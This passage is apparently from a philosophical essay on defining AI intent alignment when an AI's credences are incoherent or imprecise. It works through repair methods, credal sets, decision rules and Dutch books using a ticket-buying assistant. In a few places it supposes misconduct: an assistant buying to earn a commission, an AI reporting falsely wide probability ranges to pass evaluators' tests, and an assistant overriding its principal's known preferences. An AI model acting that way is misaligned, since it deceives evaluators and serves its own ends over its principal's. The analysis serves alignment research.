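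The model also allows some readings to be more reliable than others. One subject estimated the probabilities of dying from cancer, heart disease and three other kinds of cause, and the five numbers summed to only 0.83. Lindley and colleagues asked for a range around each estimate and made larger adjustments where the range was wider. If $q_i$ is the reported probability and $v_i$ is the variance of its error, the repaired value is

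$$q_i + \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}\Bigl(1 - \sum_j q_j\Bigr).$$

This approach handles Joshua's case well. His credence in heads rests on a known chance, so it has almost no error and nearly the whole correction goes to tails. The assistant's two credences alone don't settle its repaired credence in rain, which could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 depending on which of the two is more reliable. The assistant should buy the ticket if the variance for rain is more than 1.5 times the variance for no rain.

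Lindley and colleagues distinguish this *internal* approach, which estimates the subject's own probabilities, from an *external* one, in which the investigator uses the reports as evidence about the event itself. In their example, a subject gives 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its negation. The internal estimate is 0.65. The external estimate is 0.77, because the investigator regards the subject as a good forecaster and thinks a good forecaster would be unlikely to give those numbers if the event weren't going to happen. With the same assumptions, the assistant's 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.71 internally and about 0.85 externally. An investigator using the external approach would buy the ticket. But the 0.85 is the investigator's probability of rain, not the AI's, so the AI's failure to act on it wouldn't show bad motives. Only the internal approach fits a criterion that judges the AI by its own beliefs.

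The internal approach only makes sense if there are coherent beliefs behind the reports. For language models, this is doubtful in at least some cases. Random noise should average out, but some of the gaps Potash measured persisted across wordings, and Li and colleagues' two ways of reading Qwen's probabilities erred in opposite directions. These errors are systematic, so an evaluator would have to model each reading method's bias before correcting for it. If the AI's underlying credences are themselves incoherent, the method has no coherent credences to recover. Pettigrew sets measurement error aside for this reason and assumes that the credences he repairs are the agent's true ones.

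Lindley and colleagues also point out that their investigator needs coherent opinions about how reliable the subject is. If these opinions were incoherent, someone would have to reconcile them first, and they accept that this regress has to stop at an assumption of coherence somewhere. That assumption is tolerable when the investigator is a separate person with time to think, but it would be less so if the AI had to reconcile its own beliefs with the same faculties that made them incoherent.

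### Whose beliefs the repair describes

Before repairing the AI's credences, the evaluator must decide what counts as a credence. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a language model's internal probabilities concern the next token (roughly, the next word) and aren't by themselves degrees of belief. It considers taking the probability of a "yes" answer as the model's credence, which is reasonable but still a convention. For the repair, the evaluator must also choose a distance measure, a list of propositions and perhaps a set of weights.

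Hess and Levine suggest that coherence might help to find the beliefs in the first place. They build on a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that trains a *probe*, a simple function that reads a credence from the model's internal activity, by rewarding it when its credences in a statement and the statement's negation sum to 1. Hess and Levine propose using many probes, at different layers and with different phrasings, and measuring how far their readings are from the nearest coherent function. If the distance is small, we might say that the model has beliefs about the subject. If it is large, the model may have no beliefs about the subject, or the probes may have missed them. They report no test of this proposal on a language model. If they are right, the repair is most trustworthy when the AI is already nearly coherent, and in that case it changes the AI's credences least.

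If an AI is clearly incoherent, the repaired credences are hard to regard as its own. The assistant never had a credence of 0.7 in rain. If it buys the ticket, it acts against a number that the evaluator calculated, and that conflict is poor evidence about what it was trying to do. If the assistant had instead noticed the conflict in its credences and settled on 0.7 before acting, they would have been coherent when it acted, and the original criterion would apply without repair.

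The most promising compromise is to ask how the AI would resolve the conflict if someone pointed it out. Lindley and colleagues consider letting human subjects do this, though they think the discipline of a formal model is useful. It seems feasible for some language models, since the one Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely became almost coherent when it was given all the related questions together. The resulting credences would come from the AI's own judgment, and an AI in Joshua's position could use what it knows about the coin. But they might differ from the credences that guided the original choice. An assistant that bought the ticket to earn a commission could settle on 0.75 afterwards, and the evaluator would need some other way to tell whether it was being honest.

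## Treating the AI's beliefs as a set of probability functions

Lindley and colleagues' method could put the purchasing assistant's credence in rain anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on which of the assistant's two numbers is more reliable. An evaluator could keep the whole range instead of choosing one value. The assistant's beliefs would then be a *credal set*, a set $\mathcal{P}$ of coherent probability functions that together represent its opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion.

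The *lower probability* of a proposition $X$ is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(X) = \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} p(X).$$

Since every function in the set is coherent, the upper probability of rain is 1 minus the lower probability of no rain.

### When incoherent numbers can be lower bounds

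If the assistant's 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain are lower probabilities, they no longer conflict, and the probability of rain ranges from 0.6 to 0.8. The two numbers fall short of 1 by 0.2, which is the width of this range. One can interpret that width as the degree to which the assistant's evidence supports neither outcome.

This changes how the assistant bets. De Finetti assumed that someone who won't buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and that Peter Walley later built a theory on separate buying and selling prices. On Walley's theory, the assistant's buying price for a bet on rain is 60 and its selling price is 80, as they were under Pruss's shifted level-set integral, so it again refuses the Dutch book.

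Incoherent beliefs can't always be reread as a set of probability functions. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) applies Walley's test for a sure loss to lower bounds. The credal set, which contains every probability function that satisfies the bounds, is empty exactly when the bounds fail this test. For a proposition and its negation, they fail when the two lower bounds sum to more than 1. For example, no probability function gives at least 0.99 to both rain and no rain. We could read the two 0.99s as *upper* bounds instead, but then the probability of rain could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, so an agent that was nearly certain of both would be represented as having almost no opinion about either.

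For some credences, the set of probability functions is empty whether the credences are read as lower bounds or as upper bounds. In Pettigrew's example, Cináed assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, but 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 to the four combinations of rain and wind. Those last four credences sum to 1, so a probability function that gives each combination at least its credence must match all four exactly. It then gives rain 0.4, which is below the lower bound of 0.6. If the credences are upper bounds, the function must again match all four exactly, and it gives no rain 0.6, which is above the upper bound of 0.4.

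Other credences can be read as either lower or upper bounds, but the two readings conflict. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock example, the model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two narrow ranges and 0.8167 to the wide range that they make up. If these numbers are lower bounds, the probability of the wide range is at least 0.8167. If they are upper bounds, it is at most 0.7833, the sum of the bounds on the two narrow ranges. No probability function can therefore satisfy both readings.

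When the lower-bound reading works, it avoids a problem with the nearest coherent approximation. When the assistant also had credence 0.25 in heavy rain and 0.25 in light rain, including those credences in the repair changed its credence in rain. As lower bounds, they only require rain to be at least 0.5 likely, which rules out nothing in the range of 0.6 to 0.8, so the range stays the same. If the two credences were 0.35 each, they would require rain to be at least 0.7 likely, and the range would narrow to 0.7 to 0.8.

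### What the rereading claims about the AI

An evaluator who replaces "60% confident of rain" with "*at least* 60% confident of rain" is making a claim about the assistant's mind that the numbers 0.6 and 0.2 are not enough to support.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who did much to develop the theory, wrote that someone may decline to give a precise probability because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't warrant one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, adds that even an ideal reasoner's probabilities could stay imprecise after unlimited reflection, because reflection can't make up for missing information. Incoherence, by contrast, can disappear without any new information, as it almost did when Andrews and Sarkar put all their questions into one prompt.

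Besides asking for an upper limit, an evaluator could test the claim with small changes in price. Suppose the assistant treats buying the ticket and declining it as equally acceptable at 72. If its credence is exactly 0.72, lowering the price to 71 should make it prefer to buy. If its credence ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, both options should remain acceptable at 71, since declining still has the higher expected value under some functions in the set. In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a small improvement to one option breaks a tie between options that an agent values equally, but needn't settle a choice between options that it can't compare.

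Alternatively, the assistant may have one precise credence between 0.6 and 0.8 that the evaluator doesn't know. The original belief-relative criterion then has a definite answer, and the set represents the evaluator's ignorance. If buying is best under some functions in the set, the assistant *may* have done what its credence required. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't define alignment for an AI that has no precise credence.

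### Four definitions

Let $E_p(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,U_H(a,s)$ be the principal's expected utility from act $a$ under one function $p$. There are several ways to extend "maximizes the principal's expected utility" to a whole set of functions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare three rules for rational choice: E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, maximality, which Walley favored, and Γ-maximin. Adding a stricter rule, which we can call unanimity, gives four possible definitions of intent alignment:

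| Rule | The AI is intent-aligned if it chooses an act $a$ such that |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | for every $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$ and every alternative $b$, $E_p(a) \ge E_p(b)$ |
| E-admissibility | for some $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$, every alternative $b$ has $E_p(a) \ge E_p(b)$ |
| Maximality | for every alternative $b$, some $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$ has $E_p(a) \ge E_p(b)$ |
| Γ-maximin | for every alternative $b$, $\min_p E_p(a) \ge \min_p E_p(b)$ |

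Unanimity requires the act to be best under every function in the set, and E-admissibility requires it to be best under at least one. Maximality requires only that no single alternative beats the act under every function. Γ-maximin requires the act's lowest expected utility across the functions to be at least as high as any alternative's. If the set contains just one function, all four rules reduce to the belief-relative criterion.

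For the ticket that costs 72, the expected gain from buying is

$$E_p(\text{buy}) = 28\,p(\text{rain}) - 72\,(1 - p(\text{rain})) = 100\,p(\text{rain}) - 72,$$

which runs from −12 when rain has probability 0.6 to +8 when it has probability 0.8. Declining is worth 0 under every function.

If alignment requires unanimity, the assistant fails whether it buys or declines, because its probability functions disagree about which is better. Unanimity can't be the definition of alignment, because it treats a lack of evidence about the weather as a fault in the assistant's motives. It works better as a sufficient condition. At a price of 50, buying has an expected gain of at least 10 under every function, so an assistant that buys has clearly made the best choice given its beliefs.

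E-admissibility and maximality let the assistant either buy or decline. Troffaes notes that these two rules always agree when there are only two options. Both rules still require buying at any price below 60 and declining at any price above 80. Between those prices, they permit either choice whatever the assistant's motive. An assistant that pays 79 for the ticket to earn a commission will pass, because the most optimistic function in its set gives an expected gain of 1.

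Schervish and colleagues explain that Levi's own theory is lexicographic, meaning that it applies further tests to the options that pass E-admissibility. One of these tests concerns security, roughly how bad the outcome could be. In the ticket example, this test would favor declining, since buying could cost the principal 72.

Γ-maximin also requires the assistant to decline, because the worst expected gain from buying is −12. Pruss's shifted level-set integral gave the same number for the assistant's original credences. The methods agree here because both count the missing 0.2 against whichever act the assistant is considering.

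But the act Γ-maximin recommends can depend on the principal's other interests. Suppose the principal already stands to receive 100 if it doesn't rain. If the assistant buys the ticket, the principal ends up with 28 whatever the weather. If it declines, the principal gets nothing if it rains and 100 if it doesn't, which has an expected value between 20 and 40. The lowest expected value is now 28 for buying and 20 for declining, so under Γ-maximin the assistant should buy, even though the difference between the two acts is the same as before under every function. The other three rules compare acts one function at a time, so they give the same result in both situations. Schervish and colleagues note that Γ-maximin violates the independence postulate of expected utility theory, and this reversal is one consequence. To apply the rule, an evaluator has to know what else the principal owns, even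 if the principal's utility is linear in money.

### Separating maximality from E-admissibility

With three options, maximality and E-admissibility can disagree. Schervish and colleagues show this with an example that we can adapt to the weather. An AI thinks that the probability of rain is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and must choose one of these for its principal:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
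|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 1 | 0 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Bet against rain | 0 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Sure amount | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sure amount isn't E-admissible. It is better than the bet on rain only if the probability of rain is below 0.4, and better than the bet against rain only if that probability is above 0.6. No function satisfies both conditions. But the sure amount is maximal, because neither bet is better than it under every function. It is better than the bet on rain when the probability of rain is 0.3, and better than the bet against rain when that probability is 0.7. It is also the only option that Γ-maximin allows, since its worst case is 0.4 and the worst case for each bet is 0.3.

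Taking the sure amount is therefore misaligned by E-admissibility, aligned by maximality, and the only aligned choice by Γ-maximin. The case against taking it is that one of the bets has higher expected utility under every probability function in the AI's set, although which bet is better depends on the function. It seems odd to say that the AI did what was best for its principal by its own beliefs if no way of making those beliefs precise would make that true.

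On the other hand, the AI has to choose one bet, and either one may look worse than the sure 0.4. This defense of the sure amount fails if the AI can toss a fair coin to decide between the bets. The coin toss gives the principal an expected utility of 0.5 however likely rain is, so it beats the sure amount under every function, and all three rules then reject the sure amount. Troffaes shows more generally that adding all randomized options makes maximality and E-admissibility coincide, and that no mixture of other options can beat an E-admissible option under every function. Schervish and colleagues show that the result can fail for some sets of probability functions that don't include their own boundary, but that is unlikely to matter for an AI whose bounds come from reported numbers.

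So E-admissibility is the better of the two permissive definitions, at least if the AI can randomize. If it can't, an evaluator might reasonably hesitate to call it misaligned for taking 0.4, because an assistant could easily make that choice while trying to help, even though it is a poor choice by E-admissibility.

### The dispute over imprecise credences

Philosophers disagree about whether imprecise credences are ever rational. Christiano's definition doesn't require an AI's beliefs to be rational, so we might want to apply it to an AI with imprecise credences even if they never are. But the dispute affects how we should treat such an AI. If imprecision is always a mistake, there is some precise credence that the AI should have had, and a set of functions is another flaw to repair. If imprecision can be the correct response to the evidence, an evaluator who makes the AI's credences precise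 gives it an opinion it was right not to hold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument by James Joyce based on the difference between the balance of evidence and its weight. Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and know nothing about a second coin. Your evidence is balanced in both cases, so a single probability function would probably give each coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads. But you have much more evidence about the first coin. Joyce represents your opinion about the first coin as exactly 0.5, and your opinion about the second as the whole range from 0 to 1.

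Defenders of precise credences reply that a single function can represent this difference too. Another toss would hardly change your credence about the familiar coin, but could change your credence about the unknown one a lot. The encyclopedia accepts this, but objects that the reply doesn't explain why someone might sensibly prefer to bet on the familiar coin.

Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet that a marble drawn at random is red than that it is blue. They would also rather bet that it is *not* red than that it is *not* blue. In both cases they prefer the bet with known odds. No single probability function fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. The preferences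 make sense if the person's beliefs are a set of functions that all give red a probability of 1/3 but give blue probabilities ranging from 0 to 2/3, and the person dislikes not knowing the odds. Some experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than people used to think. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation, that people are suspicious of bets because whoever offers one often has an advantage.

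The best-known argument against imprecision is Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Elga argues that no good rule exists for acting on imprecise credences, because any such rule will let an agent turn down two bets that together guarantee a gain. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of rule forbids turning down both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that this kind of rule has counterintuitive results elsewhere, and that a rule can legitimately permit turning down both bets. Sarah Moss explains people's conflicting intuitions about the bets by comparing Elga's case to a moral dilemma, where intuitions about what an agent may do also conflict.

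The encyclopedia adds that even if Elga were right about decision rules, this wouldn't show that imprecise credences are a bad model of belief. When people can't compare two valuable things, they face similar trouble over a series of choices, but it doesn't follow that all values are comparable. This is a good defense of imprecise belief, but it helps less with alignment, because a definition of alignment has to connect beliefs with choices. Even someone who thinks imprecise credences are perfectly rational needs one of the four rules, or another one, to say which choices an aligned AI could make. Bradley's thesis defends sets of probabilities and applies them to climate policy, but concludes that making decisions with them is inevitably difficult.

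Miriam Schoenfield defends a middle position, that evidence always supports a precise credence but real agents needn't have one because their computing power is limited. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that her account covers every case. If Schoenfield is right, though, imprecision is a limit on an AI's competence, and an AI with imprecise credences should still be able to count as aligned under Christiano's definition.

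### Whose attitude to ambiguity should count

A choice is *risky* if the agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and *ambiguous* if it knows them only partly or not at all. Someone who prefers known odds, as in Ellsberg's example, is averse to ambiguity. The choice of decision rule depends on one's attitude to ambiguity. An AI that follows Γ-maximin acts like a very ambiguity-averse person, while one that maximizes the best case would buy the ticket for its possible gain of 8.

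Ordinary decision theory can leave the attitude to ambiguity up to the agent, because the agent holds the beliefs and also has the interests at stake. The belief-relative criterion, however, takes utilities from the principal and credences from the AI. An attitude to ambiguity is neither a utility nor a credence, so the criterion doesn't specify whose attitude to use.

The principal's attitude to ambiguity has to be part of the decision rule, because the utility function $U_H$ can't represent it. It can represent an attitude to risk. For instance, if a principal fears large losses, $U_H$ falls steeply as money runs out. But in Ellsberg's example, the person either wins or loses, and the two preferences contradict each other whatever utilities we give to winning and losing, as long as winning is better.

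The simplest way to do this is to give the pessimism a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and score each act by

$$\alpha \min_p E_p(a) + (1-\alpha)\max_p E_p(a).$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, this rule is Γ-maximin. Buying the ticket scores $-12\alpha + 8(1-\alpha) = 8 - 20\alpha$, so an aligned assistant buys it if $\alpha$ is below 0.4 and declines if $\alpha$ is above 0.4. We still have to decide whether $\alpha$ should describe the assistant or its principal.

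The argument for using the AI's attitude to ambiguity, rather than the principal's, is that the ambiguity comes from the AI's evidence. The principal may have seen a good forecast and have a precise credence in rain, or may never have thought about ambiguity. People who hire an adviser usually expect the adviser to use their own judgment when the evidence is thin, and deciding how to treat thin evidence seems to be part of that judgment. A sincere assistant that is more cautious than its principal would be less useful, but it might still be trying to help.

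The argument for using the principal's attitude to unknown odds is that people care about how others take chances on their behalf. If a principal has said she is happy to accept unknown odds, an assistant that keeps declining bets because of their worst case is imposing its own preferences on her. A financial adviser would be doing the same if he put every client's savings in government bonds because he would be nervous holding anything else. An AI that did this while serving millions of people would impose the same attitude on all of them.

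The principal's attitude to ambiguity seems the better choice, so long as we use the attitude the AI *believes* she has, following Christiano's *de dicto* reading. An assistant that declines the ticket because it wrongly thinks its principal hates ambiguity is still aligned, like the one that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. If it knows she doesn't mind ambiguity and declines anyway, it has put its own preference ahead of hers.

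Using the principal's attitude doesn't always produce an answer, because the AI's beliefs about $\alpha$ may also be imprecise, and some principals have no settled attitude. In those cases it seems best to accept any act that would be right for some plausible value of $\alpha$. In the ticket example, both buying and declining would then be acceptable.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed their own theory of choice with sets of probability functions, called *infra-Bayesianism*. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to the problem of *nonrealizability*. Standard guarantees about Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. An AI in the real world can't meet this condition, because the world is far more complicated than anything the AI can represent and includes the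 AI itself.

The theory replaces precise hypotheses with imprecise ones. Suppose an AI is predicting a sequence of bits in which every second bit comes from a fair coin and the others come from a process too complicated to model. Its precise hypotheses may all be false. But it can consider the hypothesis that every second bit is random and the rest could be anything. This hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability functions, one of which is correct, and the AI can learn to rely on the set without knowing which function is the correct one.

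Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents a simpler version that uses credal sets, which are a special case of the objects in the full theory. The agent follows the minimax rule. For each policy $\pi$, it considers the highest expected loss that any function in the set allows, and it picks a policy for which this is lowest:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\, E_p[L(\pi)].$$

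If the loss is the negative of the principal's utility, this is Γ-maximin applied to whole policies. An infra-Bayesian assistant whose probabilities for rain range from 0.6 to 0.8 would decline the ticket if that were its only decision.

The main reason for considering the worst case here is that it provides a guarantee. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected loss can't be higher than the worst case it planned for. This reason doesn't depend on the principal disliking ambiguity. A principal might well want an AI with such a guarantee, but that is a reason to build AIs that follow Γ-maximin, and it doesn't show that an AI that follows another rule isn't trying to help. Infra-Bayesianism also doesn't cover credences like Cináed's, since it starts from a set that contains at least one probability function.

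### Very wide sets

All four definitions become less useful as the set grows. Suppose the assistant's probability of rain ranges from $0.7 - w$ to $0.7 + w$. The expected gain from buying the ticket for 72 ranges from $-2 - 100w$ to $-2 + 100w$. If $w$ is below 0.02, declining is better under every function, and all four rules give the same answer. Once $w$ is above 0.02, no option satisfies unanimity and both options satisfy E-admissibility and maximality, however wide the range becomes.

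In the extreme case, the range is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the assistant could either pay 99 for the ticket or refuse to pay 1 for it and still pass E-admissibility and maximality. An AI that chose tickets purely by commission could therefore never fail on a bet about the weather. Under unanimity, however, an act passes only if it is at least as good as every alternative in every state. Few real decisions include such an act, so nearly every AI with a very wide set of probability functions would count as misaligned.

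Γ-maximin still gives an answer, but the answer is not always sensible. Troffaes notes that under complete ignorance it reduces to comparing the worst possible outcomes, so the assistant would refuse a ticket that cost 1 and could pay 100. If some function in the set assigns probability 1 to a disaster that no act can prevent, and no outcome is worse than that disaster, then every act has the same worst case and Γ-maximin permits all of them.

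An AI that wants to hide its motives can pass the permissive tests dishonestly by reporting a wide range of probabilities, which makes more of its choices acceptable. An evaluator would have to check whether the AI acts as though its range were that wide when it has nothing to gain. For example, an assistant that claims to have no idea whether it will rain, but confidently cancels its principal's picnic, probably has a narrower range than it reports.

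Evidence can also widen a range, which is called *dilation*. The encyclopedia describes a case by Roger White. Someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. They paint over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and toss it. The claim lands face up. Before you saw this, your probability for heads was exactly 0.5. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability for heads is the same as your probability for the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. Before seeing the coin, an AI in this position would have had to pay 45 for a bet returning 100 on heads under all four rules. Afterward, the permissive rules would let it buy or refuse the bet, and Γ-maximin would require it to refuse.

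An AI whose probabilities for an event range from 0 to 1 can't narrow that range by learning. Suppose the assistant reads a forecast that is nine times as likely to appear if it is going to rain as if it isn't. This multiplies each function's odds of rain by nine. Probabilities of 0 and 1 stay the same, and the others still fill the space between them. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Walley thought it an acceptable result of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that a slightly narrower range can behave much better. If the assistant starts with a range from 0.01 to 0.99, then after three such independent forecasts its lowest probability for rain is about 0.88, and all four rules require it to buy the ticket for 72. If it starts with a range from 0 to 1, it can read any number of forecasts and still pass the permissive tests whether it buys or declines.

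## Judging single decisions or the whole course of conduct

Repairing an AI's credences, or replacing them with a set of probability functions, can change beliefs that have little to do with the decision being evaluated. *Action-wise evaluation* uses only the credences that bear on that decision. An act is aligned if it is best for the principal by those credences, and contradictions elsewhere in the AI's beliefs don't matter.

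The best argument for this approach is that most decisions depend on a small part of an agent's beliefs, which may be coherent even if the whole isn't. Suppose the purchasing assistant, whose credences are still 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, can book a hotel room today or wait until tomorrow. It has credence 0.3 that the price will fall by 40 and 0.7 that it will rise by 20. Waiting has an expected gain of 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 20 = −2, so an aligned assistant books today, even though its credences about the weather are incoherent. Probably no real agent is coherent about everything, so a definition that required full coherence would never apply.

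Action-wise evaluation also suits agents with several separate sets of beliefs. Hedden mentions Robert Stalnaker's view that someone with apparently inconsistent beliefs has several belief states, each consistent, which govern their actions in different situations. An AI with unstable credences might be like this. Suppose the assistant gives rain a probability of 0.6 under one wording of a question and 0.8 under another, but its credences are coherent each time. An evaluator can then judge each choice by the credences the assistant had at the time.

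But incoherence is hard to confine to one subject. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz calls it "infectious", because an agent that violates additivity in one place will violate it in many others. Suppose the assistant thinks that the weather and the hotel price are independent, and multiplies its credences accordingly. It then has credence 0.18 in "rain and a lower price" and 0.06 in "no rain and a lower price". These sum to 0.24, but its credence in a lower price is 0.3. This is harmless here, because it shrinks every term in the calculation by a fifth and waiting still scores below zero. But if the assistant's credences in the four combinations of weather and price added up to 0.3 for a lower price and only 0.5 for a higher one, waiting would score 2 and come out as the better choice. To get the sensible answer, the evaluator has to leave the weather out of the calculation.

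### Which credences bear on a decision

One option is to count only the credences that are logically relevant to the decision. The cost of the room depends on the price and not on the weather, so the assistant's credences about the price would count and its credences about rain wouldn't. But "rain and a lower price" is also logically relevant to the price, because it entails that the price will be lower. If every proposition with such a connection counts, then most of the belief state counts. If only the coarsest propositions that fix the payoffs count, tiny changes in the payoffs can reverse the verdict, as happened when one of Cináed's bets paid an extra penny in windy weather.

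The other option is to count the credences that produced the choice. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives an example of how much this can leave out. A buyer believes that a car is two years old and that it has done 200,000 miles. The first belief is some reason to pay £5,000 for the car, and the second is some reason to sell it for £500 immediately after buying it. A buyer who acted on each belief in turn would lose £4,500. There is nothing wrong with holding both beliefs, and a buyer who considered them together would never pay £5,000.

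Suppose that an AI buys this car for its principal, and that only its belief about the car's age influenced the purchase. The AI fails if all logically relevant beliefs count, because the mileage is relevant, but it passes if only the beliefs that produced the purchase count. The right verdict depends on why the mileage played no part. If the AI overlooked it, that is the kind of mistake that is compatible with intent alignment under Christiano's definition. But if the AI ignored it because the dealer was paying a commission, the AI wasn't trying to help.

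Counting only the credences that produced a choice is closer to Christiano's idea, because a belief that didn't influence the choice is weak evidence of what the AI was trying to do. But this approach has the same weakness as relying on the AI's own partition, since the AI may have left out the other beliefs for a purpose of its own.

### Aligned acts that add up to a loss

Even when it is clear which credences bear on each decision, a series of aligned acts can be certain to harm the principal. Suppose the assistant prices bets by Ramsey's Thesis, and values a ticket that pays 100 if it rains at 60 and a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't rain at 20. The assistant sells the rain ticket to a vendor for 65, then accepts the vendor's offer of 25 for the no-rain ticket. Each sale seems to gain the principal 5. But the assistant has taken in 90 and must pay out 100 whether or not it rains, so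 the principal loses 10.

It is hard to say which sale was the mistake. The first was good for anybody whose credence in rain is below 0.65, since it left the principal to lose 35 if it rained and gain 65 if it didn't. The second turned this gamble into a certain loss of 10, which is better than the gamble for anybody whose credence in rain is above 0.75. Only the combination is clearly bad, and action-wise evaluation covers each sale only separately.

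The direct formula avoids this loss. It scores the first sale at −8, as it did when Cináed received the same offer, so the assistant refuses. It scores the second sale at 0, so the assistant may accept, but that sale alone can't guarantee a loss. Under this formula, the two tickets are worth 75 and 25, which sum to 100, as a coherent agent's prices would.

Hedden uses cases like this to argue that an agent can be incoherent without being exploitable. Put in terms of the weather, his main example is an agent who considers rain, snow and dry weather. It has credence 0.7 in rain, 0 in snow, 0 in dry weather and 0 in "snow or dry". It has credence 0.8 in "rain or snow" and in "rain or dry", and only 0.9 that one of the three will happen. These credences violate two of the axioms. But every proposition that is true if it rains has positive credence, and its negation has credence 0. An agent using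 the formula therefore rejects any bet on these propositions that would lose money if it rains, so no set of bets it accepts can lose money in all three kinds of weather.

This protection doesn't extend to every incoherent agent. Hedden acknowledges that if an agent's credences in each proposition and its negation sum to 1, the formula gives the same prices as Ramsey's Thesis, and any remaining incoherence leaves the agent open to a Dutch book. Suppose the assistant has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.25 in heavy rain and 0.25 in light rain, and credences of 0.4, 0.75 and 0.75 in their negations. It will buy a ticket on rain for 59 and sell tickets on heavy rain and on light rain for 26 each, because the formula scores each trade at 1. The payouts always cancel, so the principal loses 7 whether or not it rains.

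One might reply that a sincere assistant wouldn't consider the offers one at a time. Schwarz notes that an agent who cares about the net result of all its transactions has no clear reason to make every trade in a Dutch book. To derive the sure loss, he has to imagine an agent who cares only about the money it makes on the present transaction. A principal cares how much money she ends up with. If the assistant knows that both offers are coming, it should see that the two sales together lose 10 and refuse to make both. An assistant that knows this and still judges each sale separately is either reasoning badly or pursuing something other than what its principal wants.

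### Elga's pair of bets

If an AI's credences are imprecise, judging its choices one by one can let it throw away a certain gain. Elga's argument against imprecise credences rests on a pair of bets offered one right after the other. We can take them to be about rain:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain if rain has probability 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 |
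| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 |

The agent knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and won't change its mind about rain in between. Each bet is optional under E-admissibility when considered separately, because some probability functions in the agent's set favor accepting it and others favor refusing it. So the agent may refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5.

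Elga says that a pair like this exists for any agent with an imprecise probability. Suppose an assistant's probability of rain ranges from 0.6 to 0.8. A vendor offers it a ticket for 72 that pays 100 if it rains, and then a ticket for 25 that pays 100 if it doesn't. The expected gain ranges from −12 to 8 on the first ticket and from −5 to 15 on the second, so the assistant may refuse each. If it refuses both, it misses a sure gain of 3, because the two tickets together cost 97 and pay 100 whatever the weather.

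Alignment depends on whether an assistant that refuses both tickets could still have been doing its best for its principal. Some defenders of imprecise credences permit refusing both, despite the loss. Elga reports that Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two different decisions, and thought that requiring it would make probability judgments too rigid over time. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) also defends permitting both refusals, and argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong. These arguments may be enough to defend the agent's rationality. But an assistant that foresaw both offers and refused them has turned down a certain gain of 3 units for its principal. If it was trying to make her as much money as it could, it must have failed to consider the two offers together.

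Another reply is to let earlier choices constrain later ones. Refusing the rain ticket at 72 is best only if the probability of rain is at most 0.72. If the assistant then drops every probability function that gives rain a higher probability, its remaining functions value the no-rain ticket at 28 or more, so it has to buy that ticket for 25. Elga considers a rule like this and objects that it makes agents change their opinions without evidence. For example, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain once they chose the poncho.

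An evaluator can avoid this objection by narrowing the set in its own records, without asking the AI to change its beliefs. The evaluator would list the functions that all of the AI's acts so far could have maximized, and fail the AI once none was left. But each choice can shrink the list, and after enough choices, an AI with good reason not to hold a precise opinion would have to act as if it held one. Elga similarly objects that rules deriving an exact price from an imprecise belief remove the point of having imprecise beliefs.

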